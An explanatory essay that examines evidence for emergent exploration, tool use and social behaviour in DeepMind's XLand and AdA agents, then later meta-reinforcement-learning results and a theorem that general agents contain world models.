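One possible setting would reject any task in which the agent scored more than 450 in any of its ten episodes. Another would require the agent to beat the random policy by at least two points in all ten. The thresholds also changed during training. Several agents trained in parallel, each with its own thresholds, and the system occasionally replaced a weaker agent with a copy of a stronger one, slightly altering the copy's thresholds. From the third generation on, the filter selected stronger opponents and more competitive games with fewer options, although no one had programmed it to favor them.

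The team trained five generations of agents in this way. Each generation's best agent became an opponent for later generations, and agents in the next generation learned to imitate it for their first 4 billion steps. The first two generations trained on the exploration objective, self reward-play, and the team selected the agents that earned some reward on the most tasks. The last three trained on the ordinary reward, and the team favoured agents that did well across the whole range of tasks, including those they found hardest. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, which combined about 700,000 games with 4,000 worlds.

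### Scores on new tasks

Raw scores are hard to compare across games, since some goals take much longer to reach than others. Stooke and colleagues divided each score by an estimate of the best score that a fixed set of earlier agents could achieve, so the result can exceed 100%. They then looked at percentiles, where a 10th percentile of 82%, for example, means the agent scored at least 82% on nine tasks out of ten.

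| Result on the test tasks | After generation two | After generation five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks with any reward ("participation") | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile of normalised score | 23% | 82% |
| Median normalised score | 79% | 112% |

Almost all of the remaining 5% were tasks in which the agent had to make another player hold an object or stand on a certain floor, which the team judged impossible even for a human. In one other task, a rare physics error had put the target out of reach. The agent therefore earned some reward in every generated test task that a person could have solved. This is a weak standard, since one rewarded step out of 900 is enough to meet it, but the 10th percentile shows that the agent did much better on most tasks.

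The team also designed 42 tasks by hand, many of them unlike anything in training. The last agent earned reward in 36, including hide-and-seek and capture the flag, neither of which it had trained on. One of the 36 only requires the agent to stay where it is. The team then trained the agent on a selection of these tasks for another 100 million steps, which took about 30 minutes. Its average score rose from 39% to 77% of 900 points, a limit no agent could exceed. An agent trained from random weights for the same 30 minutes reached 9% and earned no reward on most of the tasks.

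This shows that XLand training is a useful starting point for new tasks, but not that it saves effort overall, because the XLand-trained agent already had 2,000 times as much experience before the comparison began. A designer who needed an agent for only one of these tasks might have done better to train on that task for longer.

### What the reported behaviours rest on

Stooke and colleagues call several of the agent's behaviours general heuristics, meaning they are useful in many tasks rather than ideal for any one, but the evidence is stronger for some of these behaviours than for others.

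The main example of trial-and-error rearrangement is an episode in which the agent has three cubes in an open room and must place the black and yellow cubes near the purple one but not near each other. The solution is a row with the purple cube in the middle. The agent repeatedly brings the cubes together, looks at them, and moves them again. About 50 seconds into the episode, it "stumbles upon" an arrangement that works, as the team puts it, and leaves the cubes alone from then on. The team suggests that this behavior "could be" a fallback for when the agent doesn't know the answer.

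The word "experimentation" implies that the agent learns something from each failed attempt, but an agent that shuffled the cubes blindly and stopped when the goal was met would look much the same. Suppose only one of 12 equally likely arrangements were correct. An agent that never repeated a failed arrangement would find the correct one within six attempts 50% of the time, compared with 41% for an agent with no memory of its attempts. Researchers could not distinguish the two from one episode, but they could from hundreds if they recorded how often the agent returned to a failed arrangement.

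The improvised ramp also comes from filmed episodes, in one of which the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on an upper floor in a world with no ramp. It searched around the block, then began to throw objects about. After roughly five seconds, a slab landed with one end on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab with its gadget, walked up it and reached the pyramid. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been looking for a ramp underneath the objects, or may simply disturb its surroundings when it has no better idea. Either way, the slab could have landed there by luck, but the agent made good use of it by freezing it and walking up it.

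DeepMind published further clips in which the agent reaches the same pyramid in different ways, so the success was not a single accident. The company writes that the behaviours "often appear to be accidental, but still we see them occur consistently". It gives no success rate for the ramp, so we cannot compare the agent with one that throws objects at random. The different solutions fit the pattern in hide-and-seek, where the designers found it easier to predict that agents would use objects than how they would use them.

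The evidence that the agent switches between options is stronger, though the team had partly built this behaviour in. The agent's network contains a module that estimates the value of each option separately and shifts towards whichever looks best. In the filmed case, the agent was carrying a black pyramid towards an orange floor when a yellow sphere came into view. Putting the pyramid near the sphere would also satisfy its goal, and it did that instead. In a larger test, the team replaced the goal partway through an episode in 500 single-condition tasks. The agent then scored almost as well as it did when its memory was wiped at the change, even though its goals had never changed within an episode during training. The team thinks the module's design is probably part of the reason, since it keeps the agent's memory of the world separate from its goal.

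The evidence is strongest for the agent's ability to recognise success without seeing the reward. The team took 180,000 moments from test episodes and arranged the network's internal states on a map that placed similar states close together. Using only a state's position on the map, they could tell whether the agent was in a rewarded state with at least 80% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But training had taught the network nearly this exact skill. Alongside its main objective, the network had to predict which conditions in its goal currently held, and it received the correct answers during training. Working out from those conditions whether the goal is met takes only simple logic. A forecast that this agent would recognise success would therefore have been right, but not very informative.

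### How much of the experimentation was trained

Self reward-play makes the same question harder to avoid for experimentation. It replaces the ordinary reward r<sub>t</sub> with

$$r_t^{\text{srp}} = |r_t - r_{t-1}|,$$

so the agent earns a point whenever its goal changes from unmet to met, or from met to unmet. Suppose the goal is to have a yellow sphere near a purple pyramid. Under the ordinary reward, an agent that brings them together and then does nothing earns a point at every remaining step. Under self reward-play it earns one point in total, and has to separate them to earn another.

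The discount factor also drops to zero whenever the agent earns a point. Rewards after the next change therefore don't affect the current decision, and the agent tries to bring about that change as soon as possible. With the team's usual discount factor of 0.99, a change ten steps away is worth about 0.9 and one 100 steps away about 0.37. According to Stooke and colleagues, the ordinary reward discourages agents from touching things, since a careless move can undo a success they cannot see. Agents trained with self reward-play don't have that reason to be cautious.

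To find out how much this mattered, they trained agents from scratch with parts of the method removed. The full method reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps. Removing any one of self reward-play, the zero discount or the task filter lowered participation significantly, and agents trained without any of the three learned nothing useful. As the designers had expected, rewarding change helped agents find rewarded states.

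However, the ablation measured participation, not trial and error. Nobody gave the three-cube puzzle to an agent whose whole ancestry had trained without self reward-play, so we don't know whether varied games alone would have produced the same behaviour.

The last three generations did not use self reward-play, but they could have inherited its effects. Each new generation imitated its teacher only at steps where it was not already being rewarded. The agents of generation three therefore copied an agent trained to change things, and did so when they were not being rewarded, as in the cube puzzle. Imitation lasted only 4 billion steps, a small part of each agent's training in the last generation. If moving objects had been useless under the ordinary reward, the later training would probably have eliminated it. Self reward-play most likely introduced the habit, which persisted because it was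 useful across the variety of tasks.

Self reward-play does not explain why the agent stops at the right moment, because it would have rewarded the agent for breaking up the correct arrangement. The agent probably learned to stop in generations three to five, when every step in a rewarded state earned a point. The behaviour in the film can then be explained as a combination of three things the training directly encouraged: disturbing objects, recognising when the conditions hold, and staying put once they do. The designers had not trained the agent to combine all three on this puzzle. Someone who knew the training recipe could plausibly have forecast that it would, but the paper contains no such forecast.

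### A hypothesis about avoiding conflict

The paper contains one claim close to a general forecast. Stooke and colleagues hypothesised that, as training progressed, agents might come to avoid conflict with other players when they had an alternative. They built a probe task to test this. One agent could earn reward by putting either a purple or a yellow sphere on an orange floor. The other earned reward when the yellow sphere was on a grey floor. The spheres were equally far away, so the first agent's only apparent reason to choose purple was to avoid conflict with the other.

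The team had saved 13 checkpoints, or copies of the agent, at intervals of 10 billion steps during the last generation. They paired each checkpoint with itself and with every other, and ran 1,000 episodes for each of the 169 pairings. According to the main text, all the multi-agent tests used 1,000 different worlds per pairing, but according to the appendix, all the episodes in this test took place in a single world.

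When checkpoints played against copies of themselves, the later ones avoided conflict more often, as the team had hypothesised, and scored no lower. The earliest checkpoint kept choosing the contested sphere and earned less as its opponents became better trained. None of these checkpoints had trained against one another, so the tendency to avoid conflict must have come from other tasks.

This is better evidence than a film because the hypothesis specified a tendency and a direction, and the result could have contradicted it. But the test used only one world, so the agents might simply have come to prefer purple spheres, or whatever was on that side of the room. They could not see each other's goals, so an agent avoiding conflict would have had to infer from the other player's movements which sphere it wanted. Giving the other player the purple sphere as its target would have tested this,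 because a preference for purple could not explain the first agent switching to yellow.

The effective sample is also smaller than 169,000 episodes, because all 13 checkpoints come from one line of training. The episodes measure that agent's behaviour precisely, but they cannot show how often a new run with a different seed would develop the same tendency. The paper does not state a probability, a pass mark or when the team formed the hypothesis.

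A second social test, a version of Chicken played in 1,000 worlds, gave a similar result. In Chicken, each player does best by dominating a partner who gives way, but both get nothing if neither gives way. Later checkpoints cooperated more with copies of themselves and dominated the earliest checkpoints. The team describes these results as observations, not as predicted outcomes.

### Where tool use and experimentation stopped

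The agent never earned any reward in six of the 42 hand-designed tasks.

| Task | What the agent had to do |
| --- | --- |
| Find Cube With Teaser | Reach a cube that was in view but had no direct path to it |
| Tool Use Climb 1 | Use objects to reach a target on a higher floor |
| Tool Use Gap 2 | Reach an object on the far side of a wide gap |
| Make Follow Easy | Lead a player that follows the agent onto a certain floor |
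| Make Follow Hard | Do the same with a smaller, higher floor |
| Sheep Herder | Make another player stand near certain objects |

The failure on Tool Use Climb 1 is puzzling because the task's description matches the task in the ramp films. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The films may come from a different world, or the entry may be a mistake. Either way, the films don't prove that the agent could reliably build a ramp when it needed one.

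The agent's failures with gaps are easier to explain. In these tasks, the agent had to lay something across a chasm to reach its target. Instead it fell in and could not get out, although the paper lists some reward on a version with a narrower gap. Training worlds had no inescapable pits, so falling had never done more than delay an agent a little. The designers could have forecast this failure by reading the rules of their own world generator. A useful general forecast would have been that agents will not learn to avoid a danger that training never contains.

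The agent also failed in worlds where it had to build several ramps in a row to climb from floor to floor. Throwing objects until one lands well can solve a problem that needs only one lucky placement. But if each placement succeeded by chance in one episode out of ten, three in a row would succeed in one out of a thousand. To succeed reliably, the agent would have to place ramps deliberately, and perhaps save objects for later ones. So the evidence of "tool use" in XLand shows the agent exploiting one helpful arrangement of objects, but not planning a series of them.

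The agent's experimentation was similarly limited in the Make Follow tasks, where it had to lead another player to the right floor. The other player followed the agent, so the agent only needed to walk there. But it could not see the other player's goal, so it would have had to discover that the player was following it by moving and watching what happened. Stooke and colleagues report that it did not do this, and that it used trial and error with objects but not with other players. The task filter may partly explain this, because it rejects tasks in which the agent never beats a random policy. Goals that involve moving another player are usually impossible in XLand, so the agent would have had little practice at them. After 30 minutes of further training on Make Follow Easy, it learned to lead the player consistently.

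### Later training on XLand-like tasks

Much of the later work uses XLand-MiniGrid, a small 2D version that runs thousands of worlds at once on a single graphics processor. In the usual setup, the agent isn't told its goal or the rules by which objects change into one another, and has to work them out by acting (*State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). DeepMind studied learning across repeated attempts in its successor agent, AdA.

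*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) used XLand-MiniGrid to test directly whether training an agent to explore makes it explore. The agent trained without any reward from the environment. A second policy searched each world for states that the agent would find hard to reach, and the agent practised reaching those of intermediate difficulty. Pappalardo then counted how many unseen goals the agent reached within 20 episodes. Across three sets of tasks and four seeds, it reached more than twice as many as either a random policy or DIAYN, an older method that also trains without rewards. Unlike the XLand films, this result comes with a base rate and repeated runs. But in two of the three sets, the agent got no reward on 60% of the tasks, even after adapting to them for up to 30 episodes.

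The kind of goal the agent practised on also affected what it could do elsewhere. In one version, a goal specified how many of each object the world should contain. In another, it specified the agent's position and the exact layout of the grid. Pappalardo tested both on other grid tasks, again with four seeds:

| New task | Random policy | Trained on object counts | Trained on exact layouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
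| Unlock a door | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Find the goal in a large empty room | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.53 |

The scores for the empty room varied so much between seeds that the difference between the agents may be due to chance, but the differences for doors are much larger than the variation between seeds. Both agents had trained to explore, but only one could deal with locked doors. A forecast that they would "explore better than a random policy" would not have predicted this difference.

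Some evidence suggests that exploration also carries over in more realistic 3D settings. *Remember to be Curious* (2026) describes an agent that learned to explore scanned indoor scenes and then moved through two AI-generated worlds, a hobbit village and a spaceship, with only two and three collisions respectively in 256 steps. Two worlds are too few to show how often this would work.

Later results on coordinating with other players partly conflict. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports that training on many cooperative tasks with the same partner can improve coordination with new partners, which would suggest that varied worlds teach social skills too. But *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where varied worlds were not enough. In its foraging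 game, two agents earn reward only when both stand on the same one of two goal squares. Agents trained by self-play with many different goal positions coped well with new positions, but their scores dropped when they met a new partner.

Zhang and colleagues then trained an agent with varied partners as well as varied worlds. They also had it predict what would happen next, which requires anticipating the partner's moves. With new partners in new positions, it scored about twice as much as the agent trained on varied worlds alone. Its internal states also came to reflect its partner's skill. In the cooking game Overcooked, 73 people played with agents trained by six different methods and scored highest with the one trained this way.

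These games show that varied worlds and varied partners can produce different competences. But none of them requires an agent to lead its partner, so they don't show that more varied partners would have enabled XLand's agents to solve the Make Follow tasks. XLand's agents trained on millions of tasks, but their partners were a few earlier agents, one policy that did nothing and one that acted at random. A forecaster who knew only that training was "diverse" would not have known which kind of competence to expect.

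## AdA: exploration predicted from the structure of the training tasks

In 2023 DeepMind followed its XLand agents with AdA, short for Adaptive Agent. Some rules of its training tasks were hidden from it, but it got several attempts at each task and kept its memory between them. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, report that AdA tried combinations of objects until it found one that worked, and then used it. Someone who knew how the tasks were built could have forecast this behavior before training, using an argument published four years earlier.

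### Hidden rules and repeated trials

AdA's environment, XLand 2.0, keeps the generated landscapes and movable objects of the original XLand and adds production rules. Each rule has a condition, such as "the yellow sphere is near the black cube", and a list of new objects. When the condition is met, the objects in it disappear and the new ones appear. A task can hide the whole rule from the agent, only one of its objects, or only the relation that triggers it.

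In a probe task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the agent must hold a black cube, but the world contains none at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys objects that the agent needs to make it. The agent can only tell which pair of objects triggers which rule by trying one.

Each attempt, or trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then returns to its starting state with the same rules, and only the direction the agent faces is different. In training, an episode consists of one to six trials, and the agent's memory lasts for the whole episode. A pair that failed in the first trial will fail again in the second, and the agent can remember that it failed. This is meta-reinforcement learning, in which training across many tasks teaches an agent how to learn within a new one. The network's weights do not change after training, so AdA has to keep anything it learns about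 a new task in its memory.

### Why testing pays

Suppose an agent has six trials and can try one of four object pairs in each. Only one pair scores a point, and it is the same pair in every trial. An agent that remembers earlier trials can try a new pair each time until one scores, then repeat that pair. It is equally likely to find the right pair on trial one, two, three or four, which gives it 6, 5, 4 or 3 points, or 4.5 on average. An agent that chooses at random averages 1.5.

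| Trial | Expected reward, systematic testing | Expected reward, random choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 1.00 each | 0.25 each |
| Total | 4.50 | 1.50 |

If there were only one trial, both agents would earn 0.25 on average, so training would not favour either. The advantage also disappears if the rewarded pair changes at random after every trial, or if the agent's memory is not kept between trials. The forecast that agents will learn to test pairs systematically therefore depends on memory and on repeated trials with the same rewarded pair, and a designer can check for both before training starts.

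The forecast doesn't cover the order in which the agent tries the pairs. Each of the 24 possible orders earns 4.5 on average, so runs with different seeds could settle on different ones.

This example is an easy case because the agent gives up no reward by testing. After a failure, an untried pair is always more likely to work than the one that failed, so an agent that maximised only its next reward would also test systematically.

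### From the best policy to the trained one

The example shows which policy is best, but training also has to find it. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why it should tend to. Let θ stand for the hidden facts of a task, such as which pair pays, and let P(θ) be the probability that training generates a task with those facts. Training maximises the average reward over all tasks,

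$$J(\pi) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t \,\Big|\, \theta, \pi\Big].$$

The agent never observes θ, so its policy can depend only on the history h of what it has seen, done and earned. Now take all the training episodes in which the agent tried pair A first and earned nothing. Pair A never pays in these episodes, and each of the other pairs pays in a third of them. A policy that does well on average over these episodes must act as if each remaining pair had a one-in-three chance. This is also the answer that Bayes' rule gives:

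$$P(\theta \mid h) = \frac{P(h \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(h \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}.$$

Nobody has to program this rule into the agent, because the training episodes already occur in the right proportions. A policy that maximises J is called Bayes-optimal. It gets at least as much reward on average as any other policy with the same information, and it gathers information whenever doing so increases expected total reward.

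Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on tasks simple enough that the optimal behaviour could be calculated. Ten were prediction tasks and four were bandit problems with two options (arms) with unknown payoffs. They trained ten networks on each task. The networks differed early in training, but by the end all performed almost exactly as well as the Bayes-optimal agent. For the bandits, the team compared rewards rather than actions, because several policies can be equally good, so the result supports a forecast of how well the networks will explore, but not of which option they will try first. The networks' internal states also closely matched the running statistics that an optimal agent would keep, which relates to the theorems on world models in the next section.

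An agent can explore optimally in this sense without exploring carefully. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents are neutral towards risk, since only the expected return matters to them. Such an agent would accept a gamble with a 99% chance of gaining 1 point and a 1% chance of losing 50, because it gains 0.49 points on average.

### What AdA learned

The theory assumes that training reaches the optimum, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". For AdA, whether training could do so depended heavily on the choice of training tasks and the type of memory.

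XLand 2.0 allows more than 10<sup>40</sup> tasks. DeepMind generated a pool of 25 billion and replaced the first XLand's task filter with a curriculum that favours tasks with high regret, meaning those on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible performance. Nobody knows the best possible performance on a new task, so the curriculum estimates regret from the errors in the agent's predictions of reward. It uses only the last trial of each episode, because errors in earlier trials may just mean that the agent is still exploring. Agents trained on tasks drawn uniformly from the pool did much worse.

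AdA's memory is a transformer, a network that can refer directly to stored records of earlier steps. A plain recurrent network must compress its whole past into one state of fixed size. Bauer and colleagues found that plain recurrent networks could not adapt in XLand 2.0, but that a recurrent network with a mechanism for looking up 64 stored states recovered most of the transformer's performance.

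Yet the networks that Mikulik and colleagues trained to near-optimal behaviour were recurrent too. Their episodes had only 20 steps, each with a simple observation, while six trials in XLand 2.0 can last 1,800 steps, each with an image. "The agent has memory" is therefore too vague a condition for the forecast. The memory must be able to hold the relevant information for as long as the task requires, and be trainable to do so.

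When AdA had more trials, its score in the last trial improved on more than 80% of 1,000 new generated tasks. This is better evidence than the films of the first XLand agents because it covers many tasks and compares the agent's performance with its own first attempt. But some of the improvement may come from refinement, such as finding a shorter route, rather than from experiments. The researchers could see both in Wrong Pair Disappears, where AdA first tried combinations until it reached the solution or a dead end, then collected the right objects more efficiently in later trials.

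AdA was compared with 100 human players on 30 hand-designed probe tasks, after the players had completed 23 practice tasks. Each player had only one allotment of trials on a given task, from one to eight, because people cannot forget a task and start again. With more trials, the median scores of AdA and the players rose at about the same rate. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the rate of improvement is a fairer comparison than the scores themselves. This comparison covers only the time spent on a new task. AdA had already trained for about five weeks on 64 specialised chips, including a week spent training a smaller agent that AdA imitated at first.

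There were exceptions in both directions. People could solve Spacer Tool, in which the player must push two objects together with a third, but AdA could not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. AdA could solve a version of Small Workstation, which requires delicate handling of objects, but people could not.

Larger transformers, longer memories and more training tasks all improved performance, and the first two helped most when the agent had many trials. But when agents trained only in an empty room, transformers with more than 42 million parameters did worse than smaller ones. And without a teacher to imitate, a transformer with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million.

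The number of trials in training also affected how long the agents kept learning. Agents trained on up to six trials stopped improving after 13. Agents trained on up to 24 trials, with a longer memory, continued to adapt for more than 30 minutes. This fits the argument from repetition, although most of these comparisons used a single seed. In a separate check, five seeds of one version of AdA gave similar scores.

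### When exploring costs reward

Suppose we add a fifth pair to the example, and the agent knows that it earns 0.5 points in every trial. Choosing it six times earns 3 points. Testing the other four pairs still earns 4.5 on average, so a Bayes-optimal agent will test them. But the first test now gives up a certain 0.5 points for an expected 0.25.

Early in training, an agent is bad at using what it discovers. Suppose that after finding the rewarding pair, it returns to that pair with probability q in each remaining trial and otherwise earns nothing. On average, 3.5 trials remain after the discovery, so testing earns 1 + 3.5q points. This beats the safe pair only if q is above about 0.57. Below that, training will discourage testing. An agent that stops testing gets no practice at returning to a good pair, so it can keep choosing the safe pair indefinitely.

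Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found this failure in practice. They used bandits in which one safe arm always gave a reward of 0.5 and the others averaged zero, though some gave much more. RL², a standard method that trains one policy with memory to maximise total reward, averaged 56.1 points over 100 pulls. In four of its five runs, the agent learned to pull only the safe arm and scored exactly 50. When they changed the safe arm's reward to zero, RL² explored well.

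Their alternative, First-Explore, trains two policies. The first explores, and training reinforces the episodes that help the second policy get more reward afterwards. The second is trained to maximize reward in a single episode, using what the first has found. Because the exploring policy is not trained to maximize its own reward, training no longer discourages exploration that sacrifices reward. After training, a search determines how many episodes to explore before switching to the second policy. First-Explore averaged 127.7 points on the bandits, slightly more than Thompson sampling, a method designed for such problems.

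The difference was starker in a set of mazes where each of three locations was more likely to give a penalty than a reward. In all five runs, the RL² agent learned to spin on the spot and earned nothing. First-Explore averaged 0.47 points, against a maximum of about 0.64. But its exploring policy does not avoid penalties, and Norman and Clune warn that a robot cook trained this way might try dangerous actions while exploring.

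All these tasks provided repetition and memory, so a forecast based on only those two conditions would have been wrong for most of the RL² runs. The forecaster also has to ask whether exploring reduces reward before the agent has learned to use what it finds.

AdA is trained with a version of RL². It is unclear whether it would give up reward to gain information. The agent is told how many trials remain, so it could take more risks to explore at the start of a long episode. Bauer and colleagues found that its first-trial scores were almost identical in one-trial and eight-trial episodes. They suggest that this may be the best policy for XLand 2.0, or that their training may have encouraged short-sighted behaviour. A perfect agent would show the same pattern in the first example, where testing loses no reward.

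### Later tests of the conditions

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) removed the conditions one at a time. They fine-tuned a language model to choose among three arms, with no bonus for exploring, and scored it on a scale from 0 for random choice to 1 for perfect knowledge of the arms. The model scored 0.70 when the payoffs stayed the same for 30 episodes on average, and 0.04 when they changed after every episode. Cutting its memory from 1,024 tokens (the units in which the model reads its history) to 32 lowered the score from 0.70 to −0.05.

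These results agree with the argument, but they partly follow from the design. If the payoffs change after every choice, no policy can beat random choice, so a score near zero doesn't show whether the agent still tries to explore. Training the model to maximise only the current episode's reward was more informative. It still explored about as well on the bandits, but its score in a small grid world fell from 0.67 to 0.41. Looking ahead seems to matter more when finding a reward takes several steps. The training data also came from random actions, so exploration could not stop during training, which may have protected the model from the problem RL² had.

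Agents can also explore within a single trial. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes a task in which an agent must cross a grid along an invisible path, and every wrong step sends it back to the start. The path stays the same until the episode ends, so a wrong step is worth risking only if the agent remembers which steps were safe.

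Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied the idea to a language model with 4 billion parameters. Their method, LaMer, gives the model three attempts at a task and has it write a reflection after each failure. Success on a later attempt also counts, at a discount, towards the reward for earlier ones. They compared it with the best of several ordinary reinforcement learning methods, using the same number of attempts in training:

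| Task | Ordinary training, first attempt | Ordinary training, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop (online shopping) | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

The model with ordinary training gained little from further attempts. In Minesweeper, it solved 52% of the boards on the first attempt and 55% within three. If each attempt had an independent 52% chance of success, it would have solved 89% within three. Some boards were no doubt too hard for it, but LaMer solved 74%, which suggests that the model was repeating its mistakes on many of the others.

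In Minesweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt but better overall, as one would expect if it gave up some early success for information. It may also have done worse on first attempts because it had less practice at them, since part of its training went to second and third attempts. The gain in Sokoban can't come from discovering hidden facts, because the whole board is visible. The model was probably learning from its planning errors, so a higher score after repeated attempts is not always evidence of exploration.

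### What the forecast added

DeepMind designed XLand 2.0 to require experimentation. It hid the rules, repeated the trials and added dead ends that penalise agents for triggering every rule they can. Experiments are almost the only way for an agent to get the information it needs to solve such tasks consistently. The prediction that the agent would experiment if training succeeded was therefore nearly certain and not very informative.

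Whether training would succeed was much less certain. Bauer and colleagues note that in Alchemy, the earlier benchmark that inspired their production rules, a small transformer trained by a similar method did only marginally better than a random heuristic. Plain recurrent networks failed in XLand 2.0. If a forecaster in 2022 had given training a 50% chance of success and thought a successful agent 95% likely to experiment, their forecast for exploration would have been about 48%. Nearly all of the doubt would have been about the training method, and the Bayes-optimal argument is of little help in judging that.

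The argument could still have produced a forecast precise enough to be proved wrong. One of AdA's probe tasks has three spheres. One of them creates the goal object when the agent holds it, and the agent has time to reach only one sphere per trial. An agent that tests the spheres systematically should succeed in a third of first trials, two thirds of second trials and all third trials. An agent that doesn't use its memory should stay at a third. A forecaster could have published these numbers before training, along with a probability that AdA would come close to the systematic agent's success rates.

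Ortega and colleagues consider the reverse question of what property tasks must have to produce a competence that designers want. They knew of no adequate formal language for answering this in general. They also show that meta-learning can arise without anyone planning it, when an agent with limited memory learns from a single long stream of data. The agent's memory repeatedly returns to the same state, which divides the stream into segments that act like separate training tasks. Designers cannot easily control what such an agent learns to do, and nobody will have designed those tasks to require experimentation.

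## World models: a competence deduced from general success

The forecast for AdA was made by working out what kind of agent would do well on the training tasks. A forecaster can also assume that an agent is successful and deduce what it must know. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at DeepMind, 2025) proves that an agent which reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's architecture or training, so it covers agents that nobody has built yet.

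The conclusion was not obvious. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that an agent could act intelligently without representing it. Many later agents learned without an explicit model and still did well across a range of tasks, which seemed to support him.

### Models, goals and failure rates

People use "world model" to mean many things, including video predictors and learned simulators, and Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". Richens and colleagues define it narrowly, as a set of estimates of the environment's transition probabilities whose error stays within a known limit. The transition probability P<sub>ss′</sub>(a) is the probability that the environment moves from state s to state s′ when the agent takes action a.

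A goal-conditioned policy chooses actions based on its goal and what has happened so far. The simplest goals are to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. Sub-goals can form a sequence, and the goal depth is the number of sub-goals in it. For example, "Go to the kitchen, turn on the dishwasher, then return to the charger" has a depth of three. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer, and its depth is then the number of sub-goals in the longest alternative.

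The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal ψ up to depth n,

$$P(\psi \text{ achieved by the agent}) \geq (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\psi \text{ achieved by } \pi).$$

If the best possible policy achieves a goal 50% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

The theorem also requires a simple environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, fixed probabilities, and some route from every state to every other. The agent must see the full state and choose its actions deterministically.

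### How accurate the model must be

Under these assumptions, the agent's policy determines an estimate of every transition probability, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition that happens half the time, the bound works out as follows:

| Goal depth | Perfect agent (δ = 0) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
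| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

Making the goals a hundred times deeper cuts the maximum error in the agent's world model by a factor of ten. Depth can also make up for unreliability. An agent that does only a tenth as well as the best policy on goals of depth 1,001 has the same maximum error as a perfect agent on goals of depth 101.

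The bound is much weaker for rare events. If a transition happens 1% of the time, the maximum error for a perfect agent at depth 101 is about 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself. The agent could behave as though the event never happened and still meet the theorem's conditions. So a forecast that the agent "will understand its environment" shouldn't be taken to cover rare accidents.

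### Reading the model from the agent's choices

The proof treats each goal as a bet. Suppose a robot has to pull a worn lever ten times, and each pull has a 30% chance of opening a hatch. The robot succeeds if it turns left before pulling and the hatch opens at most k times, or if it turns right before pulling and the hatch opens more than k times. It can't control whether a pull opens the hatch, so it should choose the more likely result, and its first turn shows which one it chose.

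With k = 2, the chance of at most two openings is 38%, so the robot should turn right. With k = 3, the chance of at most three is 65%, so it should turn left. An observer who raises k one step at a time and sees the robot switch at 3 can conclude that the hatch opens between about 26% and 35% of the time. More pulls narrow the range but make the goal deeper. Ten pulls require a depth of 21, because each pull needs one sub-goal for the action and another for the result, and the first turn adds one.

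The switching point is less precise when the robot is less reliable. With a failure rate of 0.4, the robot could turn left at k = 2, because the resulting 38% chance of success is more than 60% of the best available chance, 62%. The observer has to allow for this, so the error bound grows with δ.

Repeating the procedure for every transition recovers the whole model from the agent's first moves, without looking inside its network. But the example also shows how heavily the theorem depends on the agent's competence being general. An agent that bets well on how often a hatch opens knows how often it opens, almost by definition. If an agent were good at every goal its designers care about but bad at "open the hatch at most three times in ten pulls", the theorem would guarantee nothing about it.

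The result does not apply to an agent that plans only one step. To choose the lever more likely to open the hatch at the next step, the agent needs to know which lever is better, but not how often either one works. The same choice is right whether the levers work 90% and 80% of the time or 2% and 1%. If they work equally often, either choice is right, whatever the probability. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect one-step agent's choices put no limit on what any single transition probability could be. Choices on longer goals do, because those goals require the agent to weigh repeated successes against repeated failures of the same action.

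### Recovering models from imperfect agents

To test the procedure, Richens and colleagues generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount, and recovered each agent's model using a simpler set of goals. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities for some settings.

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
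| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
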